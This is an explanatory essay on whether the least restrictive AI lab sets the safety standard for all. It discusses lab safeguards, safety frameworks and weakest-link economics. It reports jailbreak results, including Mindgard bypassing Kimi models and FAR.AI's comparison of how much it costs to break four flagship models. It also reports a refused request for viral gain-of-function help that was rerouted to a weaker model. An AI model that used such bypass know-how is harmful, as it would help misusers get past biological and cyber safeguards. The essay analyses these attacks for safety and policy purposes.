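# Does the Least Restrictive AI Lab Set the Safety Standard for All?

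## What AI labs restrict and who sets the rules

Frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, limit what their models will do and who may use them. A lab may train a model to refuse certain requests, add separate software that blocks others, and reserve some abilities for customers it has vetted. Each lab sets most of these limits itself, and the limits differ from lab to lab. As a result, how much a careful lab protects the public depends partly on what less careful labs allow.

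In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on people who had tried to misuse them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and five of its cases concern biology. The physician Céline Gounder reviewed those five in *Anthropic report* (2026). She describes a group with ties to a military research institute that asked Claude for help with a grant application. The group proposed gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or do more harm. Chikungunya causes fever and sometimes months of severe joint pain. Claude refused, and the group sent the request to a different model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not say which model that was or whether it answered.

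The group's purpose is also in doubt. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can determine from Anthropic's account what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons program. Chikungunya is a public health problem in many countries, and armies, including the American one, study infectious diseases to protect their troops. So the refusal may have delayed ordinary science, and the second model may have been no use. Still, by Anthropic's account, the group kept trying after one model refused.

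### How a lab restricts a model

A language model is a very large file of numbers called parameters, or weights. To use the model, somebody has to load the file onto powerful chips and run text through it. A lab's power to restrict the model depends mostly on who holds that file.

A served model stays on servers that the company owns or rents. A user types a request into an app, or a customer's software sends one, and the servers return the model's answer. Because requests and answers pass through its own systems, the company can check both, keep records, close an account, or tighten a safeguard for every user at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest models this way.

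The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. Many people also use open-weight models through a company's servers. That company may add its own safeguards, but a user who dislikes them can switch to another host or run a private copy. The maker can't see how a private copy is used and can't recall it. Harvard's Belfer Center lists open models "outside corporate safety systems" among the factors that weaken the remaining barriers to biological misuse.

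Stealing a model's weights would give the thief much the same access as if the lab had published them, which is why labs write so much about guarding the weights in their safety policies. The more ordinary worry is a malicious user with legitimate access to the system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body that the labs support, concentrates on this kind of user.

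A lab's first safeguard against such a user is refusal training, in which developers reward the model for declining dangerous requests until it normally declines them. This behavior is stored in the weights, so a downloaded copy has it too, but a person who has the weights can remove it by training the model further.

A filter, or classifier, is a separate program that checks what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page an October 2024 outline of how it planned to use them. Under that plan, one filter scores the user's request. Another scores the answer and updates the score as the model writes, so the system can step in before the answer is complete. Slower checks run afterward, in which a small model might do the first sorting and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. When somebody finds a way past the filters, staff fix the weakness and retrain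 the filters on the new method. All of these safeguards run on the company's servers and are not included when someone downloads a model's weights.

An access control screens the user instead of the text. Under the same plan, Anthropic would vet a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of its intended work before loosening any safeguard for it. Labs need some control of this kind because the same biological knowledge can serve good or bad ends. Koblentz calls such research "multi-use", meaning that it has civilian, defensive and offensive applications. A filter that blocks every question about making a virus more transmissible will also block some vaccine researchers.

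A jailbreak can get past these safeguards. It is an input, often a long and complicated series of instructions, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. In *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, Vallance (2026) reported for the BBC that the security company Mindgard had bypassed the safeguards on two Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Mindgard's founder said that once the jailbreak worked, the model would discuss any topic and even volunteer further harmful suggestions. Moonshot began an internal review.

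Labs also look for jailbreaks in their own products. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes bounties the company pays to outsiders who get past its biological and chemical weapons filters, a program in which hundreds of people have taken part. In October 2026 the company announced that it had met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants combined. Under the industry standard that Anthropic recommends, a developer would make a strong case that its safeguards are hard to get around "reliably, sustainably". A safeguard could meet that standard and still let through an occasional harmful answer.

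### The if-then rule

A lab's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Under most frameworks, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the lab must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further.

The lab first describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping a novice make a known pathogen. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that danger becomes serious, and tests the model against it. A careless test will understate the danger, so several labs promise to draw out the model's full abilities. If the model reaches the threshold, the lab applies the safeguards its framework sets for that threshold. If the safeguards are not good enough, the lab withholds the model and, under some frameworks, stops developing it.

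OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 did in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then does not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not it plans to release it.

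The rule came into play over hacking on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert judgment and test results from the preceding few days. This wording is typical, and it means that OpenAI could no longer be confident Astra was below the threshold, not that it had shown Astra was above it.

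Anthropic has had similar trouble with a threshold for models that automate AI research. In February 2026, it judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that a confident judgment was getting harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two companies could adopt identically worded thresholds and still treat the same model differently if one read "significantly" or "sufficiently" more strictly than the other.

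### Who sets the rules

The labs wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, beginning with Anthropic in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve contained some safeguards for released models. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine (a slightly different group) gave conditions for holding back a release.

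*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI, traces California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act partly to these documents. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU's Code of Practice commits signatories to define measurable risk tiers, but in both cases each company sets its own thresholds. OpenAI has a separate document for these duties, and said when introducing it that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

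So a large developer in California must by law have a framework and follow it, but it largely chooses its own filters, thresholds and access rules. Gounder points out that no American law required Anthropic to build the filter that caught the chikungunya request. The federal government has so far preferred promises to legal requirements. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

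The table lists the developers that matter most in late 2026. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, still gives version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026). The entries for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI show what METR recorded in December 2025, when SpaceXAI's framework was under the name xAI.

| Developer | Safety framework | General approach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, maker of Claude | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 | Serves its models behind filters and exempts some trusted users from them |
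| OpenAI, maker of the GPT models | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 15, 2025 | Ties safeguards to two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical" |
| Google, maker of Gemini | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (as of December 2025) | Sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, for AI research and for models that act against their developers' intentions |
| Meta, owner of Facebook | Frontier AI Framework (as of December 2025) | Asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
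| SpaceXAI, maker of Grok | Risk Management Framework (as of December 2025) | Relies heavily on numerical scores in standard tests |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, makers of Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen | None among the twelve that METR found | Publish the weights of many of their models |

The last row differs from the others because a developer that has already published a model's weights can be stricter only with its next model, while an American lab can tighten restrictions on a current model by changing what its servers do.

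### Two claims about the laxest lab

People who worry about the least restrictive lab may have either of two concerns. One is that the loosest policy determines the risk now, because a person with a dangerous purpose needs only one sufficiently capable model that will answer. If that is right, refusals by other models only send the person elsewhere. The effective standard, meaning the protection the public gets across all available models, is then that of the least restricted capable model.

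For this to be true, refused users have to keep looking, and another model has to be roughly as able as the one that refused them, with safeguards that are absent or easy to get past. That model's answer also has to make a difference in a laboratory, where, as the Belfer Center notes, the need for equipment, trained people and experimental testing remains an obstacle, though a weakening one. The chikungunya case supports the claim that refused users keep looking but provides little evidence about the other conditions.

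The other claim, which concerns companies more than users, is that the laxest policy leads other labs to loosen theirs over time. A strict lab takes on burdens that a lax rival avoids, loses customers or falls behind, and relaxes its own rules in response. If its competitors then do the same, the result is a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a commercially driven race to the bottom "very real", but also thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it, because good practices at one lab attract talented recruits and other labs copy those practices to compete. OpenAI has at least left room in writing for loosening its rules in response to a rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said in 2025 it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

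Both ideas appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together, and that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet. This argument led Anthropic to separate what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

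Either claim could be true without the other. Misusers might all move to one lax model while every other lab kept its filters unchanged, or labs might weaken their safeguards to match a rival even though hardly any dangerous users had switched. Evidence about what users do is therefore not enough to establish what companies do, or vice versa. The claims can still reinforce each other. Managers who believe the first have less reason to keep filters that they think inconvenience honest biologists without stopping anyone dangerous, and if they drop the filters for that reason, they help make the second claim true.

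## Three ways in which separate safety efforts add up

If the loosest policy sets the effective standard, only the smallest of the labs' separate safety efforts counts. Economists have studied this pattern since 1983, when Jack Hirshleifer of the University of California, Los Angeles, re-examined the theory of public goods. A public good is a benefit, such as a sea wall or clean air, that people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it. The standard theory added up everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer pointed out that many real cases don't work that way.

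### Sum, minimum and maximum

Hirshleifer's main example is an imaginary low-lying island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point and floods the whole island, so the lowest dyke sets everyone's protection and extra height elsewhere is useless. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks repeats some examples that later writers added, including a convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship.

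The economist Hal Varian uses a city wall to distinguish three cases in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper about computer systems. The table gives his formulas, where x₁, x₂ and so on are the efforts of the individual builders and X is the protection that everybody gets.

| Case | Formula | The city's defense |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | The wall's strength depends on all the builders' work together |
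| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | The enemy climbs over at the lowest point |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | The city has several walls, and only the highest matters |

Many situations fall in between. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes them by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. If every weight is one, this gives the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero, this is the weakest-link case. If the weights decline gradually, the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls such situations "weaker link".

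No single formula fits all of AI safety. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply all three in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They treat the joint development of safety tests as total effort, because it takes many contributors. A new way to prove mathematically that a system behaves as intended would be a best shot, since one group could discover it and everyone could use it. Basic monitoring is their weakest-link example. Every country that develops AI would need it, because unsafe development in one place could endanger the rest, much as a local outbreak can become a pandemic. A lab's filters look at first like another weakest link, because they don't screen requests sent to a rival.

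### Who makes the effort

Varian also worked out how much effort participants would choose to make in each case. Each participant gains a value v if the system holds and pays a cost c for each unit of effort. Effort makes the system more reliable, but each extra unit helps less than the one before, so a participant stops when another unit would cost more than it is worth to them. The amount of effort they choose therefore depends on the ratio of v to c.

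Suppose the chance of a disaster is e^(−X), so each unit of protection reduces it by the same proportion. A lab acting alone would stop adding protection once the chance fell to c/v. A hypothetical Lab A values safety at 20 times the cost of a unit of effort, so it would stop at 5%. Lab B's ratio is only 2, perhaps because it has less of a reputation to lose or because safeguards would drive away more of its customers, so it would stop at 50%.

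If the efforts add up, A makes all the effort. Once A has cut the chance of disaster to 5%, any further reduction would take more effort than it is worth to B, so B free rides and contributes nothing. The same happens under best shot. In the weakest-link case, B can't rely on A, but A gains nothing by going beyond B's level, so both labs stop at 50%. Varian shows that, in general, the participant with the highest benefit-cost ratio determines reliability under total effort, and the one with the lowest ratio determines it under weakest link.

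So the main problem with a weakest link is that A gives up, however much it cares about the harm. Free riding is a smaller problem, which fits the experiments of Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, where people free rode least in the weakest-link case and most under best shot. Within this model, then, the claim about where misusers go leads directly to the claim about labs loosening their rules. Equally, if B improved, A would want to follow, up to the level it preferred all along.

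The two labs could also get stuck below 50% protection. If each expects the other to do nothing, neither has a reason to start. Likewise, if each expects the other to stop at a given level, up to the one B prefers, neither has a reason to go further. Varian thinks the highest of these levels is the most likely outcome, because both labs prefer it to the others. If one lab moves first and the other can see what it did, that level is the only possible outcome.

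When the cost of effort differs between participants, new entrants make a total-effort system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with low costs, but they make a weakest-link system less reliable, because it is also more likely to include someone with high costs. If all the participants are identical, a weakest-link group of any size chooses the level of effort that is best for the group. Varian's weakest-link problem therefore comes from differences between participants, which is why a single unusual lab could do so much damage.

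In that last result, "best for the group" means best for the people who make the effort, but most of the possible victims of an AI-assisted attack don't work at AI labs. Blomquist and colleagues note that a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but can't capture all the benefits. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, similarly argues that companies invest too little in preparing for when prevention fails, because the costs fall on a few and the benefits on many. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, adds that the developers the experts hold primarily responsible also face competitive pressure against precaution. Even identical labs that matched one another's efforts perfectly might therefore settle on a level that is too low for everyone else.

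Penalties would also have to differ between the cases. Under total effort, Varian would fine whichever participant can prevent failure at the lowest cost. With a weakest link, everyone has to act, so Varian uses a negligence rule, in which a court sets a level of due care and anyone who fell below it pays for the damage. That level also tells each participant what to expect of the others, so they are less likely to get stuck at a low level of effort.

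Brooks thinks economists have been too quick to accept the island example. An anxious islander could build a wall all the way around their own land. If the island is a square and two people own half each, this owner needs a wall as long as three sides of the island instead of two. Together the two owners build five sides of wall where four would have protected the whole island, but the careful owner stays dry even if the neighbor is careless.

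Whether a lab can do something similar depends on the danger. A lab can protect its customers from its own chatbot's bad medical advice whatever its rivals do, but it can't protect them from a virus that somebody made with help from a rival's AI.

### Four premises about misuse

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, comes close to stating the weakest-link claim. FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking four leading models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. A gap that wide makes the claim important, but the claim is true only if four other conditions hold.

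**One success is enough to cause the harm.** This is most plausible when the user needs a piece of information. Once somebody has the missing step in a procedure, refusals elsewhere can't undo that. It is less plausible when the user needs months of help with failed experiments and broken equipment, because one answer won't be enough. It also describes fraud and harassment poorly, because each success adds to the damage.

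**A malicious user may not find or be able to use the laxest model.** Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that such a user may not know which model is riskiest and may just use a famous one. They think switching models is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a hosted model to an open-weight one can take hardware and skill.

A restriction's effect also depends on who is trying to get around it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates sophisticated adversaries from opportunistic ones. A state agency or a large criminal group might steal a model's weights, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release. Opportunists mostly use what is easy to get. Commey writes the chance that an actor has found an adequate substitute after t years as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ measures how quickly that actor finds one. At the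 model's baseline value for sophisticated adversaries, 0.95, the chance after one year is 61%. For an opportunist who never finds another route, λ is zero and the chance stays at zero. These rates are assumed rather than measured, but they show how one restriction could stop an opportunist completely and only delay a sophisticated adversary.

It could delay honest people even more. In Commey's baseline, ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, find substitutes more slowly than sophisticated adversaries do, and only about half of these defenders have one after a year. If that is realistic, a strict lab could give the worst actors an advantage over the people trying to stop them. Commey doesn't conclude that labs should publish everything, because a release would also help the opportunists and nobody could undo it.

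**The laxest model is capable enough.** A model that can't help with a dangerous task isn't a weak link, however freely it answers. The minimum in the formula should therefore cover only models capable enough to help cause the harm. This condition excludes fewer models than it used to. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports OpenAI's own tests from August 2025, in which its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. But ability varies by task. Commey notes that a model could replace another for finding weaknesses in software and still be unable to carry out a break-in by itself.

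**Lax policies elsewhere would add nothing.** This is the premise a strict lab most needs to examine if it wants to know whether its own safeguards still do any good. Williams and colleagues think it unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and a user may get further with two than with either alone. A model's fame also matters. If an obscure model already answers dangerous questions and a well-known one starts to do the same, people who had never heard of the obscure one can now get help.

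### Five labs and three kinds of user

An invented example shows how much depends on the user. Suppose five labs have equally capable models. Three labs are strict, and their safeguards fail against a certain dangerous request with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. The fourth lab is loose (0.3) and the fifth is very loose (0.5).

A user who picks a lab at random succeeds with the average probability, 0.84 divided by 5, or about 17%. A user who knows which lab is weakest, and tries only that one, succeeds 50% of the time. A user who tries all five fails only if every safeguard holds. If the safeguards fail independently of one another, the chance of success is

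1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.66.

This persistent user is more likely to succeed than one who tries only the weakest lab, because each additional lab is another chance. The public is then less protected than the weakest lab's safeguards would suggest.

The next table shows how often each user succeeds if the labs change their safeguards.

| User | At the start | One of the two best labs reaches 0 | The worst lab improves to 0.1 | The three strict labs loosen to 0.5 |
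|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a lab at random | 16.8% | 16.6% | 8.8% | 46.0% |
| Picks the weakest lab | 50.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Tries all five labs | 66.4% | 66.0% | 39.5% | 95.6% |

Perfecting one of the best labs hardly helps against any of the three users. Improving the worst lab helps against all of them, although the benefit against the user who seeks out the weakest lab stops at 30%, when the other loose lab becomes the weakest. If the public could fund only one improvement, it should fund the worst lab's.

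The last column suggests that the strict labs' safeguards are useful. When these labs loosen them, the random user's success rate nearly triples and the persistent user's rises from about two in three to nineteen in twenty. Only the user who picks the weakest lab is unaffected, and that user is unusual, because they know enough to identify the weakest lab but won't try another after it refuses. People who worry about refused users usually have the persistent user in mind, and in this example the strict labs still protect the public from that user.

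The original claim could still hold in two ways. The first is if the chances of getting past each lab's safeguards are not independent. Suppose anyone skilled enough to get past a strict lab could also get past a looser one. Trying all five labs would then be no better than going to the weakest, the persistent user's chance would fall from 66% to 50%, and the strict labs' safeguards would add nothing against that user. Real safeguards probably overlap to some extent, because some jailbreaks work on several models.

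The other way is to make the worst lab worse by replacing it with an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove, so that its probability of failure is 1. The persistent user and the user who seeks out the weakest model then succeed every time, whatever the strict labs do. The user who picks at random still succeeds only 27% of the time, compared with 56% if the strict labs loosen their safeguards to a failure probability of 0.5. The weakest-link claim is therefore closest to the truth when a capable model has practically no safeguards and the people who would misuse it know about it.

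A real population would contain a mixture of users, which Hirshleifer's weights can represent. If half the users go to the weakest lab and half choose at random, they succeed 33% of the time on average. Perfecting one of the best labs leaves that figure at 33%, while improving the worst lab to 0.1 lowers it to 19%.

The arithmetic leaves out one advantage of strict labs. FAR.AI describes an attacker's search as a race in which the attacker may find a vulnerable model, give up and settle for something less severe, or attract the attention of security staff. Each attempt on a well-monitored service risks detection. A strict lab might therefore stop an attack that would have succeeded elsewhere, but only if it notices the attempt and somebody acts on it.

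### Different harms follow different formulas

The harm discussed so far is deliberate misuse, and even there, the idea that the weakest link sets overall safety is only an approximation. The approximation works best for a planned catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered virus, because one success could affect everybody and the person planning it has a strong reason to keep looking for help.

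Harm to ordinary users, by contrast, adds up across labs. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and the delusions that some people develop in long conversations with chatbots. These users didn't seek out a dangerous model but were harmed by the one they happened to use, so the total harm depends on how many people each lab exposes. Suppose a lax lab has 100 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 people. A stricter lab has 500 million users and harms one in a million, or 500 people. If the stricter lab relaxes to its rival's standard, it will harm 5,000 people, which is 4,500 more than before, even though the lax lab was already there. The biggest company may therefore matter more than the most careless one.

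With loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts in ways its developers can't stop, no outsider has to choose a model at all. Each sufficiently powerful system carries its own risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Two systems with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of 1.99%, and ten have a combined risk of 9.6%. If one of the ten has a risk of 20% and the rest stay at 1%, the total is about 27%. The reckless developer accounts for most of that, but the nine careful ones still add about seven percentage points, so each of them can reduce the danger by improving. Williams and colleagues think the actual risk could be higher than the formula gives, because several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that share a hazard. In its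 model, labs that have to spend more on safety race faster, which cancels part of the gain.

A lab could therefore be right that one of its safeguards is pointless but wrong to think the same of another. Filtering out a biological question may protect very few people if an equally capable open-weight model answers it freely. But the same lab's protections for suicidal users are still valuable whatever its rivals do.

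### When the most optimistic lab decides for everyone

One lab's decision can override the others' even if no lab is careless or greedy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a certain step alone, and each has to guess whether it would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, most may judge correctly and hold back, but it will still happen if one member is too optimistic. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a few European rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

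If each of N members has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues consider a moderately harmful step where the members' errors follow a bell curve. A single member would wrongly approve it about 16% of the time. With four members, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

The decision to publish a model's weights has this structure. Several labs may have similar models, and each may sincerely ask whether the benefits to researchers and small companies outweigh the risk of misuse. The lab with the most optimistic estimate publishes, and the others can't undo its decision because nobody can recall the weights. From outside, the result looks like a weakest link. But in Varian's model, the laxest participant gains too little from safety or spends too much on it, so a penalty can change its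 behavior, whereas a lab that has made an honest mistake already believes it is doing the right thing.

Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that members share their evidence, defer to the group, or at least require a higher estimated benefit before acting. Someone about to act alone should ask why everyone else has held back. In one of their examples, a member of a group of two should act only if they estimate the benefit to be above 0.54, on a scale where 1 is the typical size of an error. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. The reverse problem can arise when a plan needs everyone's consent, because a single overly pessimistic member can block it, as one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution.

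The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone, including conformity, loyalty to friends, and fear of punishment or of losing funding or promotion. A rule requiring even more conformity could suppress useful dissent. This is a fair warning about scientists and whistleblowers, but it is less persuasive about AI companies, because a company that publishes a powerful model can expect publicity and new users and may hear little from the people it has put at risk.

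## How far the labs' thresholds, filters and access rules differ

The five imaginary labs had safeguards that failed between 1% and 50% of the time. Outside testers have found gaps at least that wide between real labs. Labs also differ in ways a failure rate doesn't measure. They disagree about which abilities are dangerous, and some refuse far more harmless questions than others. A lab that is lax in one respect can be strict in another, so it isn't always clear which lab is the least restrictive.

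### Where each lab draws the line

The table paraphrases the thresholds of three labs for biological weapons and hacking. Google's are those in force in December 2025.

| Developer | Lower biological threshold | Higher biological threshold | Hacking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a weapon and use it | Lets a well-funded team do without a world-leading specialist | None |
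| OpenAI | Gives people with basic training meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job alone | "High": automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful weaknesses |
| Google | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | No separate level | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |

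The three lower biological thresholds all concern people without much expertise or money, but they could lead to different verdicts. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic names no baseline. To meet OpenAI's threshold, a model only has to help someone make a weapon. To meet Anthropic's, it must also help them use the weapon, which must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that was good at laboratory work but little help with spreading a pathogen might therefore reach OpenAI's threshold first.

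OpenAI's higher threshold covers a model that could help an expert go further. Anthropic's covers a model that could help a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs but lacks one of the few hundred specialists who could guide it. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it can stand in for that specialist on a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic last revised this threshold in May 2026. The version it added in March 2025 covered help to moderately resourced state programs.

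In August 2025, SpaceXAI, then called xAI, set a target for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. A capability threshold depends on what a model could do without its safeguards, but a very capable model could meet this target as long as its safeguards worked.

The labs disagree about whether to have a threshold for hacking. Anthropic's policy covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that sabotage their developers, and automated research, but has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The company does restrict hacking abilities in practice, and released its Mythos model in stages for that reason, but its policy doesn't define the level of hacking ability at which it must do so. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

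### The same ability, classed at different times

In November 2025, OpenAI described its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but below the company's "High" threshold. In February 2026, it treated the successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High", the first time it had done so for hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the safety report released with the model, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. OpenAI turned on the stronger safeguards as a precaution. A model with the same hacking ability would not have triggered any safeguards under Anthropic's framework.

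Anthropic and OpenAI added biology safeguards within a few months of each other. Anthropic introduced its strongest filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with several layers of defenses in July.

Anthropic applied those filters to Claude Opus 4 even though it hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Its policy at the time allowed it to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had been able to make that case for earlier models, but it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached the biological threshold. It therefore activated a package of filters and security measures called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

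Results near a threshold are hard to interpret. Suppose a lab treats a score of 50% on a 60-question test as the danger line, and its model answers 27 questions correctly, or 45%. With so few questions, the model's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 58%. Given this same result, a lab that waits for proof that the model has crossed the line will do nothing, while a lab that has to prove the model is below the line will add safeguards.

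More questions would narrow that range, but they wouldn't correct a test that was too easy or too hard on the model. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as keeping the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. It also gave up a promised sixfold safety margin for further scaling, because it couldn't predict with confidence how much margin a model had left. Test scores also need to reflect what a model can help someone do in a laboratory. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), by a researcher who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefense, focuses on how far such tests are from estimating real danger.

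Under a precautionary rule, a lab adds safeguards before this uncertainty is resolved, so it sometimes restricts a model that didn't need it. If one lab follows such a rule and another waits for proof, the first lab's models will become stricter months earlier, even if both labs' models have identical abilities.

### What it costs to break the filters

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, is the most direct comparison of the safeguards themselves. The researchers tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete attacks. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

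The team had 360 dangerous requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests, or 54 of the 72.

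| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and none worked on the two strongest models. Finding no success in 1,000 random attempts doesn't prove that no attack would work, because a success rate of one in a thousand would produce the same result more than a third of the time. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, so an attacker using this method would probably have to spend at least that much and might never succeed.

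The low prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The technical report also doesn't support the claim in the announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that the $58 attack draws out harmful information in every domain tested. The $58 is the average cost of an attack that works in at least one domain, and for Grok 4.5 the cheapest domain was cyber, at $24. In biology, even the expert found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, after finding ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

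For someone worried about engineered viruses, that zero matters more than the $58, but it may be an undercount. Automated graders decided whether each attack had succeeded, and when the team checked them against human judgments, they had missed about a third of the successes in biology. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score only about 67%, below the 75% it needed. Ten attacks passed on Grok 4.3, so the graders didn't miss that many for every attack, but some attacks that worked in biology may have gone uncounted. False positives were rare, at 2.3% overall, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the large totals for Grok and Gemini.

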